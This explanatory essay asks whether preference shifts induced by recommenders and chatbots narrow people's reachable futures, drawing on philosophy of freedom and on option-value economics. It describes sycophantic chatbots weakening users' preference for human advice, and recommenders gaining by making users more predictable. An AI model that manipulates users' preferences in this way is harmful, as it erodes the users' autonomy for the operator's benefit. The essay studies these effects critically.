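# How preference changes induced by AI systems can narrow people's future options

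## Preference shifts and the futures a person can reach

An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened, or not in the same form, without a system's outputs. Recommender systems, the programs that determine which videos, songs or articles people see first, can cause such shifts, as can chatbots that people turn to for advice or company. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help form the preferences they are supposed to serve, so designers cannot treat those preferences as a fixed target.

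Tastes change all the time, usually without harm. The worry is about cases where a change in what someone wants also makes certain futures much less likely for them, even though nobody has removed anything. For example, a woman might stop going to her evening class and calling her friends, although the class still meets and her friends would still answer. People who agree on all the facts of such a case can still disagree about whether she has lost an option or only changed her mind.

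### Mara's evenings

In an invented example, Mara can watch a series, read, or go to a drop-in language class each evening. Attending the class once gives her the option of taking a course abroad. At first she picks each of the three activities with probability 1/3. After a year of using a recommender, her probabilities are 0.90 for the series, 0.08 for reading and 0.02 for the class. The class is still available at the same price, and her menu, meaning the set of things she could do at a given moment if she chose to, is the same as before.

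If each evening is an independent draw, she starts with a one in three chance of going to the class on any given evening. The probability that she misses it ten evenings running is (2/3)^10, or about 0.02, so she has a 98% chance of trying it at least once. After the year, her chance of going on any given evening is 2%. The probability of missing ten in a row is then 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so her chance of trying the class at least once falls to 18%. The average wait for a first visit rises from three evenings to fifty.

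These numbers show that the size of the loss depends on the period considered, though they are not estimates for any real recommender. If Mara's probability stayed at 0.02 for a hundred evenings, she would have an 87% chance of going at least once, and with unlimited time she would almost certainly go. A low probability is harmful when there is a deadline or when it keeps falling. If hers started at 0.02 and halved every ten evenings, the chance that she would *ever* go would be only about 33%.

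### What counts as a preference, and as a shift in one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference belongs to someone and, unlike a desire, ranks one thing against another.

Beyond that, accounts differ. One tradition, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, defines preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Its opponents hold that preferences are mental states that combine with beliefs to produce choices. On the first view, Mara's new probabilities are her new preferences, whatever caused them. On the second, whether her preferences have changed depends on the cause. She may have come to like series more. She may have come to believe, wrongly, that the class is dull. Or she may like everything exactly as much as before and press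 play because the next episode is already on the screen. She has plainly changed what she wants only in the first case, but her chance of going abroad falls by the same amount in all three.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. This includes habits and emotional reactions. They also stress that preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and gives rise to new preferences. On that view, the evenings when Mara merely pressed play can in time give her a real taste for series. The broad definition suits her case because automatic processes, like reflective ones, can lower her chance of attending.

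Kanwal and Tran separate preferences into layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Mara could still want to live abroad some day even though she wants to watch the series each evening. Her choice probabilities follow the evening want, so they don't show whether she has lost the longer-term wish as well.

Whether a preference shift counts as induced also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and researchers have chosen different baselines for this comparison. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compare a recommender with one that picks items at random, and call the changes under the random one "natural preference shifts". Their ideal baseline would have been a user who could take in all the available content unaided, but nobody can collect data on such a user. *AI Alignment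 with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as influencing a person if the likely course of her preferences differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, and suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison for educational software.

How much of the change is attributed to the recommender depends on the baseline. Suppose that Mara's interest in the class would have faded anyway after a year of ordinary television, to a 0.10 chance of attending each evening. She would then have had a 65% chance of attending within ten evenings, and the recommender would have caused only the drop from 65% to 18%, not the full drop from 98%. In the original example, her chance each evening would have stayed at one third without the recommender, so the whole change is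 induced.

Studies have found shifts of this kind in people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a person or with a chatbot. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned participants to text with one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose a chatbot in future, including those who had asked for a person. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

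Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week randomised study with 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot, one designed to affirm whatever the user thought. Others had a neutral chatbot, a challenging one, or none. People normally prefer to seek advice from friends and family rather than from an AI. In the sycophantic group, this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. The effect is small, and it is relative to another chatbot rather than to no chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent with other people. Preferences therefore shifted while the available options stayed the same, with no visible change in behaviour. Three weeks is too short to show whether a shift of this size would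 eventually make some futures unlikely.

In machine learning, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use a related term, "auto-induced distributional shift", in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. It means a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. When a recommender turns Mara into a devoted viewer of series, it helps produce the clicks it will later receive as data. The term also covers changes that involve no preference shift. For example, a news site that drives away its moderate readers can change its audience without changing anyone's tastes. The change need not be harmful. A collision alarm that works well also alters the traffic data it receives, by preventing crashes.

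### Three senses of having an option

When people say that someone "has" an option, they can mean at least three things. A Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of choice over time, helps distinguish them. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and it can assign a probability to each action. The usual task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

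Mara's evenings can be modelled as a small MDP with two states, "course closed" and "course open". She starts in the first. Going to the class always moves her to the second, while watching or reading leaves her where she is. The rewards represent how much she values each step. Her habits are a policy, which gives each activity a probability of one third at the start, and probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 a year later.

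An ordinary MDP holds the reward function fixed, so it can't represent a change in a person's tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) remove that restriction in what they call a dynamic-reward MDP, where the AI chooses the actions and the person's way of valuing things can change from step to step. Tonight's recommendations can then alter Mara's tastes, which affect what she does tomorrow.

In the plainest sense, Mara has the option of going to the class if she could go tonight by choosing to. She had that option at the start and still has it. The class is also an available option, meaning that she would succeed if she tried to go, whether or not she ever would try.

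The course abroad is not on tonight's menu, since Mara has yet to attend the class. But it is reachable, because the policy "go to the class tonight" leads to it. Carroll and colleagues use "reachable" in this way for the mental states that an AI's policies could bring about in a person, whereas here the policy is Mara's own. The recommender has not changed this either. If she followed that policy, the probability of opening the course would be 1, as it was before the year began.

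A future is practically reachable if the person has a real chance of arriving at it, given how she tends to choose. To test this, we fix the policy she actually follows instead of searching through all the policies she might follow. The MDP then becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with set probabilities, and we can calculate her chance of reaching any given state.

| Sense of having an option | At the start | After the year |
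|---|---|---|
| The class is on tonight's menu | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of opening the course under the best policy for doing so | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of opening it within ten evenings, as Mara is disposed to choose | 98% | 18% |

Practical reachability is central to this subject because it shows a change in Mara's prospects that the other two measures miss. Measured only by her menus, or only by what some policy could achieve, she lost nothing over the year. The calculation does not establish how large a chance must be to count as real, and some people may consider 18% plenty.

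Moral philosophers know this as the gap between what an agent could do and what she would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the standard case, Professor Procrastinate. A graduate student asks her to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and does the work, the student gets a first-rate offer. If she declines, the student finds a mediocre reviewer and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then fails to do it, the student gets no offer. She is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would not do it. Possibilists say that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because if she agreed, the student would end up with no offer.

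We can use the distinction without settling that debate, which is about obligation. Both sides accept that what she could do differs from what she would do, but they disagree about which one bears on her duty. Mara's case adds an outside system that changes what she would do but not what she could do.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures human power in a way that is easy to mistake for practical reachability. For each goal a person might have, it estimates how likely she would be to attain that goal *if she held it*. The model of her behaviour can allow for limited rationality, which makes the test more realistic than checking whether some perfect policy exists, but the measure still assumes that she holds the goal. If Mara wanted the course abroad, she would presumably go to the class this week, so her score for that goal stays high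 even after the year, although she is now less likely to come to want it enough to go. Her score would drop only if the recommender had also weakened her ability to act on the goal, say through a habit that she could not break when she tried. Heitzig and Potham build the measure this way so that the AI does not have to guess people's actual goals, which change and are hard to identify.

Kanwal and Tran come closer to what Mara's case calls for. They argue that preserving a person's future options requires modelling how a system affects the development of her beliefs and preferences, not just which external states she could bring about. They leave open how to measure those effects.

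A recommender could take Mara from one third to 0.02 in three ways. The first is by homogenising tastes. A system that learns from millions of users may keep offering her what most of them like, until her evenings resemble everybody else's. The second is through habit. Each evening with the series makes the next one more likely, and she never finds out whether she would have enjoyed the class. The third is by optimising for predictability. Guessing "series" every evening would have been right a third of the time a year ago, and would be right nine times in ten today. A system scored on how well it predicts her choices could therefore gain by making her easier to predict.

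## Whether options can be lost when none is removed

After a year with the recommender, Mara can still do everything she could do before. Only the chance that she will do some of it has fallen. An argument that she has lost options all the same runs in four steps:

1. A person's future depends on what she would choose as well as on what she could choose.
2. A system can change what she would choose.
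3. Some of these changes make valuable futures very unlikely and hard to return to.
4. Such a change is a loss of options in the sense that matters.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and even philosophers who would reject the fourth rely on them. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) borrows a definition of power from the political scientist Mario Stoppino. Roughly, A exercises power over B when A, in his own interest, gets B to decide against something she would otherwise have done. This kind of power requires that people's conduct depend on what they would choose, and that others be able to change what they would choose.

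Stoppino sorts the forms of power by whether they act on a person's alternatives, her beliefs and values, her unconscious processes or her social surroundings. A recommender might act on several of these. It could show Mara only bad reviews of the class, start the next episode before she has made up her mind, and steer her friends to the same series so that they talk of little else. Premise 2 covers all of these, including those that do not change her tastes. The chatbot experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues also support premise 2, but they were too short to test premise 3.

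Premise 1 needs a qualification, because people can predict their own choices and act on the prediction. If Mara knows that she will press play on Thursday, she can ask a friend on Monday to pick her up for the class. The 2% is her chance if she leaves her habits alone.

### Doors that nobody wants to use

Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* set the terms of the modern debate, pictured freedom as how many doors are open to a person. Under his negative concept of liberty, she is free to the extent that other people don't stop her from acting. His positive concept is about whether she controls her own life.

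Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer's *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008) defends the barest form of the negative concept of freedom. On its definition, a person is unfree to do something if and only if the conduct or dispositions of other people prevent her from doing it. Her own preferences make no difference. In Carter's example, if a government fences off the whole Australian outback, a resident of Milan is unfree to go there even if she never wanted to. The effort required also makes no difference, as long as she could succeed. Carter is unfree to enter a neighbour's garden if the neighbour builds a three-metre wall that he cannot climb, but he is free to enter if the wall is two metres high and he could get over it with a huge effort.

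Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, summarizes this family of views as holding that how free someone is depends on the range of bodily movements she is not physically prevented from making. Mara can still make every movement that would take her to the class. By this standard, the recommender has not made her less free, and premise 4 is false if "options in the sense that matters" means freedom.

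Carter takes a good argument for this view from the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Suppose that one person threatens to fine a driver $10 for parking in a certain space, and another offers her $10,000 not to park there. The offer is much more likely to keep her out, but both work by reversing her preference between parking and not parking. So anyone who thinks that the threat takes away her freedom to park must think the same of the offer, and few people want to say that a generous offer makes someone unfree. An appealing next episode is, in effect, an offer, so if it took away Mara's freedom to attend the class, a dinner invitation for the same evening would too.

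According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), some defenders of negative freedom hold that a person's freedom depends partly on how likely others would be to constrain her future actions *if she attempted them*. This is how they explain what is wrong with living at the mercy of a kindly master. Mara's 18% chance of attending the class within ten evenings is instead the probability that she will try to go, since she would succeed if she tried.

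### The contented slave

Theorists of negative freedom have a strong reason to keep desire out of the definition of freedom. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave who wanted nothing his master forbade would be perfectly free. Berlin's original lecture came close to defining freedom this way, and he corrected it in 1969. The usual fix is to say that a free person is not prevented from doing anything she *might* want to do.

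Jon Elster studied the psychology behind such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference is adaptive, meaning that it has adjusted to what is available. Elster objected to how it forms, because the fox's taste changes without his noticing, unlike that of a person who deliberately trains herself to want less. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives a modern example. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but a new government bans medical education and he comes to prefer farming. Costella holds that Bob is less free than he was, whatever he now prefers, and that any formal ranking of freedom should reflect this.

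So people do not become freer by fitting their desires to the options they have. But the same principle counts against premise 4. Bob stopped wanting to attend medical school after the schools were closed to him, whereas Mara stopped wanting to take a language class that is still open to her. If Bob's change of heart cannot give him back an option, it is hard to see how Mara's could take one away. Someone who appeals to the contented slave to show that wants are irrelevant to freedom cannot then argue that Mara is less free because her wants changed.

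Supporters of the argument have a partial answer. Practical reachability avoids the problem with the early definition. A slave who stops wanting to leave gains no future, because his chance of leaving was zero both before and after. In general, a person's chance of reaching a future under the policy they follow can never exceed their chance under the best policy for reaching it. Contentment therefore cannot make a closed future reachable, although a change in wants can still put an open one out of reach.

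However, practical reachability can also fall without any real loss. By this measure, Mara's prospects were widest when she chose her evenings as if at random. If she had fallen in love with the class and gone every night, the futures that start with a year of reading would have become just as remote as the course abroad is now. Similarly, an honest person has almost no chance of a career in fraud, but nobody considers that a loss. A fall in practical reachability is therefore at most a sign that something may be wrong, and premise 4 needs further support.

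Costella suggests where it might come from. For her, one reason to value having options is that people express what they care about by turning some of them down. This supports the claim that an unwanted option is worth having. If Mara considers the class and decides she would rather stay in, having that option has helped to make her evening her own. If the class never crosses her mind, she isn't turning anything down. John Stuart Mill saw a similar failing in his contemporaries, who had kept all their options but stopped using them to choose. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that it did not occur to them to have any inclination except for what was customary, so they were not choosing custom over inclinations of their own.

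### When a person cannot bring herself to act

The negative view is hardest to defend when a change of will goes so deep that the person cannot act otherwise. Harry Frankfurt, in *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1993), imagines a mother who concludes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds that she cannot do it, although no one is stopping her and she hasn't changed her mind about what is best. Giving up the child would be an available option in the sense used so far, since she would succeed if she tried, but she cannot try. If a year of recommendations left Mara similarly unable to try to take the class, it would be odd to insist that she had lost nothing because the class was still open to her.

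Some negative theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes where an obstacle is from where it came from, which are often confused when an obstacle is called "internal". A phobia is in the person's head, but it may come from her genes or from somebody else's manipulation. A theorist who counts only obstacles that other people cause could therefore count a mental one, if other people caused it. Kramer's version of the theory allows this. He identifies freedom with ability and unfreedom with prevention by others, so a person can be neither free nor unfree to do something. On his view, that is true of someone who cannot bring herself to act because of an inborn fear. If other people had caused the fear, it could make her unfree. Steiner would disagree, because he counts only physical impossibility.

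This argument applies to few cases. Mara is unlikely to go to the class, but that is far from being unable to go. Frankfurt also did not think that the mother was worse off for her incapacity. He held that limits of this kind help to make people who they are, and that someone who could bring herself to do anything would hardly have a character. He contrasted these limits with the cravings of an unwilling addict, who would be rid of them if he could. But whether someone endorses a limit is a poor test here, because a system that changes what she wants may also change which of her wants she approves of.

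Changed preferences can also remove options indirectly. Carter and Kramer distinguish direct from indirect dependence of freedom on preferences. They reject the direct kind and accept the indirect kind as unavoidable and unobjectionable. If Mara and most of her classmates stay at home and the school cancels the class, her preferences have helped to remove an option, but only through the school's decision. She is then unfree to attend by anyone's definition.

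Except in those cases, premise 4 fails as a claim about freedom to act, but it may still hold as a claim about something else that matters. Carter distinguishes freedom to act, which depends on how many options a person has, from acting freely, which depends on how and why she takes one. Autonomy, which Steven Wall understands as leading one's life on one's own terms, is closely related to acting freely. His *Autonomy and Options* argues that autonomy requires options that are good, both in the person's own eyes and in fact, and that number and variety alone are not enough. If she finds none of her options worth taking, they do not serve her autonomy, however good they are.

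Wall also describes enticing options, which people tend to take up once they are offered. Some of them lead people down paths that they did not want to take when they thought about it beforehand. Adding one of these can leave a person less able to live on her own terms. This fits recommenders well, because Mara's recommender removed nothing and probably added thousands of series she could watch. She gained options by a simple count, but on Wall's account she may have lost some of her ability to live on her own terms. He adds that people also have an interest in staying open to new ways of living, some of which will entice them too.

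### Every vocation narrows

Training as a surgeon takes many years, and few people who finish it become concert pianists. A couple who marry and have three children make many other lives unlikely, most of them hard to return to. If making other lives unlikely and hard to return to counted as a loss of options, then school, work and marriage would reduce people's options far more than any feed, the stream of items that a recommender picks for someone to scroll through.

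The longer and more deeply people commit themselves to a project, the less able they are to drop it and take up another, as the philosopher Joseph Raz observed in a passage Wall quotes. Wall sees nothing wrong with this in itself. He argues that people need some options whose point is to close off others, because making binding commitments is an important way of living on one's own terms. For example, someone who could not be held to a promise would have more futures open but could not marry. After years of commitment, one option can also matter more than many new ones. Wall's example is a man who has built his life around a family farm. If the farm fails, a long list of other occupations won't make up for it.

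It is also hard to say which of the lost futures were the valuable ones. Wall assumes that worthwhile lives often have no definite ranking. A year spent watching great television drama may be neither better nor worse than a year spent learning irregular verbs, and Mara's earlier and later selves would rank them differently, so nobody can simply say that the recommender moved her from a better life to a worse one.

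None of this refutes premise 3, which requires only that some changes of preference make valuable futures unlikely and hard to return to, as some plainly do. The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is the problem, because people rightly welcome many changes that fit this description. The argument needs a way to distinguish what happened to Mara over the year from welcome changes, such as those that come with a marriage.

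Wall draws one such line in discussing what Mill wrote about Mormon women who, Mill supposed, freely entered polygamous marriages that left them in a kind of slavery. Following Joel Feinberg, Wall distinguishes an autonomously chosen life, which needs only a free choice at the start, from autonomous living, which requires a person to go on making her own decisions. The women had chosen their lives autonomously but were not living autonomously. Wall thinks autonomous living is what makes a life go better, so he accepts an equal marriage, which leaves both partners with enough to decide, but counts a marriage like these women's as a serious loss. By this standard, Mara's choice to install the recommender matters less than whether she is still making decisions about her evenings a year later.

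### Four marks of a loss

Wall draws the line according to how much a person has left to decide. Four other criteria concern the change in preference: whether she can reverse it, whether she knew about it, whether she ever tried the alternatives, and whose purpose it served.

**Reversal.** If Mara deletes the recommender ten evenings before enrolment for the course abroad closes, her chance of attending the class in time depends on whether her old habits come back. If they come back at once, the chance returns to 98%, and the narrowing lasted only as long as its cause. If her current habits persist, the chance is 18%. This is lock-in, a state that persists after its cause has gone. But permanence can also be a good sign. Elster used it to tell learning from sour grapes. If the fox's low opinion of the grapes disappears as soon as someone lowers the branch, he was fooling himself, but if he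 still holds it after tasting them, he has learned something. The reason a person doesn't go back therefore matters, since she may know better now or may be unable to face the effort.

**Knowledge.** The philosopher John Christman ties positive freedom to how desires form, whatever their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a Muslim woman who follows the fundamentalist doctrines of her community. She is positively free if she came to want this life after weighing other reasonable options that she knew were open to her, but not if indoctrination, manipulation or deceit produced the desire. Requiring full knowledge would be too strict, since nobody who marries knows what thirty years of marriage will be like. It is more reasonable to require that a person could see that a change was under way and roughly where it was heading. Mara pressed play several hundred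 times, but nobody ever asked her whether she wanted to become someone who rarely does anything else.

Someone who gives up the piano after ten years knows what she is giving up. Mara never went to the class, so her present lack of interest is weak evidence of whether she would have enjoyed it. Christman's condition is weaker than a requirement to try the alternatives, since it requires only that a person weigh them. For some alternatives, such as heroin, weighing has to be enough, because no one should have to try them before turning them down.

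Stoppino's definition of power requires that the change serve the interests of whoever brings it about, but not always that they intend it. He calls power "merely interested" when A benefits from B's changed conduct without having set out to change it. This may describe many recommenders. An operator can profit from how Mara spends her evenings without having planned to narrow what she does with them. Garnett argues in *Freedom and Indoctrination* that understanding what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination requires a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy. This makes the wrong partly a matter of how people relate to one another, which a list of options would not show.

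Four invented cases test the criteria. A woman lets a friend persuade her to go to the opera for a year, comes to love it, and is now bored by the pop music she used to enjoy. A man converts to a strict religion and gives up his old friends and his Saturday nights. A gambler stops betting, loses the urge, and signs a register that obliges casinos to turn him away. Another man watches one video about burglar alarms, and a year later he spends his evenings watching footage of break-ins and no longer invites anyone to his home.

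| Case | Can the person go back? | Did he or she know? | Had he or she tried the alternatives? | Whose purpose did it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | Yes, though pop may stay dull | Roughly | Yes | Hers and her friend's |
| Conversion | With difficulty | Depends on how it happened | Yes | His own, the congregation's or both |
| Recovered gambler | All too easily | Yes | Yes, for years | His own |
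| Break-in footage | Unclear until he stops watching | No | Yes | Mostly the platform's |
| Mara | Unclear until she stops watching | No | No | Mostly the operator's |

The opera lover is the easy case, because she knowingly lost one pleasure and gained another, in good company. The gambler's menu has shrunk, since the casino is closed to him, but he is better off because he can now spend on other things the money he used to gamble. Under Wall's principle, a poorer set of options for a time can be worth having if it makes the person's life as a whole more autonomous. Counting options would misjudge both the gambler and Mara, because he gained control of his life by losing an option, and she may have lost some control of hers even though she kept every option.

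The man with the break-in footage shows that the trial criterion is not enough on its own. He passes it because he had friends and used to enjoy seeing them, yet his loss is the clearest of the four. He did not see the change coming and would not have agreed to it if someone had described it to him at the start. His fear may also have changed his beliefs. If he now wrongly thinks that visitors are dangerous, he stays at home because of a mistake, and it is even less plausible that he has simply come to prefer a quiet life.

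Conversions have to be judged case by case, according to how they came about. Reversibility alone is a poor test because the more sincere a convert is, the less likely he is to go back, so the most wholehearted conversions would fail and shallow ones would pass. A congregation that answers a newcomer's questions and lets him keep his friends is close to Christman's example of a free choice. One that forbids him to read its critics is not, even if converts to both end up with the same beliefs and spend their Saturday nights the same way. People who agree on this may still disagree about a man who knowingly joins a community that will make his decisions for him from then on. He has lost nothing if it is enough that he chose this life autonomously, but on Wall's view he has lost a good deal.

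The criteria often give different results because reversal and trial bear on how much a person has lost, while knowledge and purpose bear mainly on whether she has a complaint against anybody. Suppose that Mara had spent the year on the sofa with a broken leg, watching series on an old DVD player, and had developed the same habits. Her chance of going abroad would be just as low, but no one would be to blame. Wall similarly argues that an option closed by nature can reduce a person's autonomy about as much as one closed by other people. He thinks wrongful interference makes things worse, but only slightly when it comes from a stranger, and much more when it comes from someone close, such as a spouse or an employer. If he is right, the same narrowing might be worse when it comes from a chatbot in which someone confides every day than from a feed that she scrolls on the bus.

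Mill would probably have given purpose and process more weight than Wall does. He thought that a person's own way of arranging his life was best "because it is his own mode", even if another plan might have been better in itself. On that view, the first question about Mara's evenings is who planned them. Wall focuses on the options she still has and whether any of them are good. Both would allow that she might, on reflection, prefer a life full of series, but neither would accept that she does merely because she keeps watching them. How much she has lost by never trying the class depends on how likely she was to enjoy it, which she has had no chance to find out.

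## Economic measures of the value of keeping options open

As long as Mara doesn't know whether she would enjoy the class, being able to go is worth something to her, even on evenings when she would rather watch a series. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping an option open beyond the value of the option a person now expects to choose. One way to calculate it starts from uncertainty about future tastes, and another starts from the chance to learn something before an irreversible decision. Economists and philosophers have also tried to rank menus of options by how much freedom they offer. Most of this work is about menus that grow or shrink, and it gives some odd results when a person's menu stays the same but her tastes change.

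### Flexibility when tastes are uncertain

The standard model comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. A person first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it, as when she books a restaurant on Monday and orders on Friday. If she already knows what she will want, only the best item on each menu matters to her. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, give the example of a shopper who has settled on one camera and regards every shop that stocks it as equally good. A shopper torn between two cameras would prefer a shop that has both.

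Kreps's first condition is that a menu is never worse than any part of it, so extra items can help but cannot hurt. The second is that if some items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proved that anyone who ranks menus consistently and meets both conditions behaves as if she might later have any of several tastes, and as if she valued each menu by averaging the worth of its best item over those tastes:

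V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

Here s is a possible taste, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is what item x would be worth to her if she had that taste. The maximum runs over the items on menu A, and the sum runs over the possible tastes.

Suppose Mara's menu has only the series and the class, and she is equally likely to end up with either of two tastes. Under one taste, the series is worth 1 and the class 0, and under the other these values are reversed. A menu with both is worth 1, because she will get what she wants whichever taste she has. A menu with only one of them is worth 0.5. The value of flexibility is the difference between the value of the pair and that of the better single item, which here is 0.5.

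Now suppose that a recommender makes the taste for series 95% likely. The pair is still worth 1, but the series alone is now worth 0.95, so flexibility is worth only 0.05. By this measure, the class matters less to her than before, but she hasn't been harmed, because the value of her menu hasn't changed. If she had only the series to begin with, the recommender would even have improved her position, from 0.5 to 0.95, by making her more likely to want what she already had.

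Ordinary learning can also reduce the value of flexibility, so the reduction alone does not show that a recommender has harmed someone. If Mara had tried both activities for a month and found that she nearly always preferred the series, her flexibility would also be worth about 0.05. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) shows that if a person's choices are consistent over time, in a sense the paper defines, the range of tastes she might have can only stay the same or shrink. People who plan coherently should therefore expect to need less flexibility as they get older, with or without a recommender.

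These numbers are also hard to recover from people's choices. Several different sets of tastes can explain the same ranking of menus in Kreps's model. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this by letting the person choose among richer menus, which makes the set of possible tastes essentially unique. They suggested that the size of this set measures how uncertain she is about the future. For Mara, though, the size is two whether the odds are even or 95 to 5, so it would not change until one taste had disappeared.

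The probabilities of future tastes are even harder to infer. If a taste becomes twice as likely but everything is worth half as much under it, the value of every menu stays the same. A researcher who saw only which menus Mara chose could not tell whether she had become more likely to want the series or had come to want it more intensely. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, separate the two by adding data on what people later choose from their menus. They also work out what the data look like when someone completely overlooks a taste she later has. Mara could easily make this mistake. If after a year she cannot imagine ever wanting to go to the class, she would give up the option without compensation, even though there is a 5% chance that she will want it.

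Mara does lose value if her menu is judged by what she wanted on the day she installed the recommender. Suppose she then thought the class was worth 1 and the series nothing, but knew she would give in and watch the series half the time. Her menu was worth 0.5 at the start and is worth 0.05 after the shift. But by the same standard she would have been better off without the series, because a menu with only the class is worth 1. This breaks Kreps's first condition, and economists use different models for people who want smaller menus. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) lists temptation and regret as known reasons for wanting a smaller menu, and adds the fear that others will judge a decision with hindsight. In its example, a physician keeps an experimental treatment off the list of options, although including it would improve her patients' average outcome, because she could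 be blamed whenever the treatment she passed over turned out to be the best.

The word "temptation" fits the gambler who signs the casino register, because he regards his urge to bet as something to resist, but whether it fits Mara is the point in dispute. If she has simply changed her mind, there is no special reason to judge her new tastes by her old ones, and a calculation that does so assumes from the start that she was harmed.

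### Learning before an irreversible decision

In the Kreps model, a person learns her taste before she has to choose. Other economists asked how much it is worth to learn something before making a decision that could also be made without knowing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered wilderness that could not be restored once developed. They showed that the usual method, which compares expected costs and benefits as if the only choice were now or never, undervalues leaving the land alone. The amount by which it undervalues this is called quasi-option value.

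A hypothetical valley illustrates how this works over two periods. Farming the valley brings in 60 in each period. Left wild, it is worth 50 in the first period and either 100 or nothing in the second, with equal chances, depending on whether its plants turn out to be useful. Converting it to farmland now gives a total of 120, while preserving it forever gives an expected total of 100. If the only choices are to convert it now or never, converting it is worth 20 more on average.

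The owner can also wait. If botanists report before the second period, she will keep the valley wild when the plants are useful and farm it when they are not. Waiting then gives 50 in the first period and an average of 80 in the second, or 130, which beats converting now. The result changes if either irreversibility or learning is missing:

| Situation | Convert now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion is permanent, and the botanists report in time | 120 | 130 |
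| Conversion is permanent, and nobody learns anything | 120 | 110 |
| Farmland can go back to being wild, and the botanists report in time | 140 | 130 |

Waiting has value here only because the owner can learn from the report and cannot freely undo the conversion. Without the report, she would farm in the second period anyway, since farming is worth 60 and preserving the valley is worth 50 on average, so waiting would only cost her money. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If she could undo the conversion for free, she might as well farm now and restore the valley later if the plants prove useful.

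Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting when one expects to learn, minus the value of waiting when one doesn't. In the valley this is 130 minus 110, or 20. Being able to farm later, instead of having to preserve the valley forever, adds another 10. The owner should convert now only if the advantage of converting now over never converting is greater than these two gains combined. Here the advantage is 20 and the gains total 30, so the owner should wait. Investors often use a different figure, from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which measures how much better off one is with the chance to wait than with a now-or-never choice. In this example it is 130 minus 120, or 10.

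This approach suits Mara better than Kreps's because she doesn't know whether she would enjoy the class but could find out. If the habit of watching series is hard to reverse, letting it set in is like converting the valley. But Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives whatever the owner does, a case that Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. Mara can find out only by going to the class, and how likely she is to go depends on her habits.

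If we use the valley's numbers and assume that one visit would resolve her uncertainty, keeping her evenings varied is worth 110 plus 20 times the probability that she goes within ten evenings. With her original habits, that probability was 98%, so the quasi-option value was 19.6 and the total was 129.6. With her habits after the year, the probability is 18%, so the quasi-option value is 3.6 and the total is 113.6, which is less than the 120 from giving in to the habit. The narrowing therefore reduces the value of keeping her evenings varied and makes further narrowing look sensible.

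This calculation uses the same numbers for how much Mara would enjoy each activity before and after the year, so it doesn't assume that her old preferences were better, as the calculation by her original tastes does. The only thing that falls is her chance of finding out which numbers apply to her, and the later Mara could regret that as much as the earlier one. The calculation therefore gives some support to the idea that a narrowing is worse when the person has never tried the alternatives. It gives no such support in the case of the man who watches break-in footage, because he already knew what it was like to have friends round.

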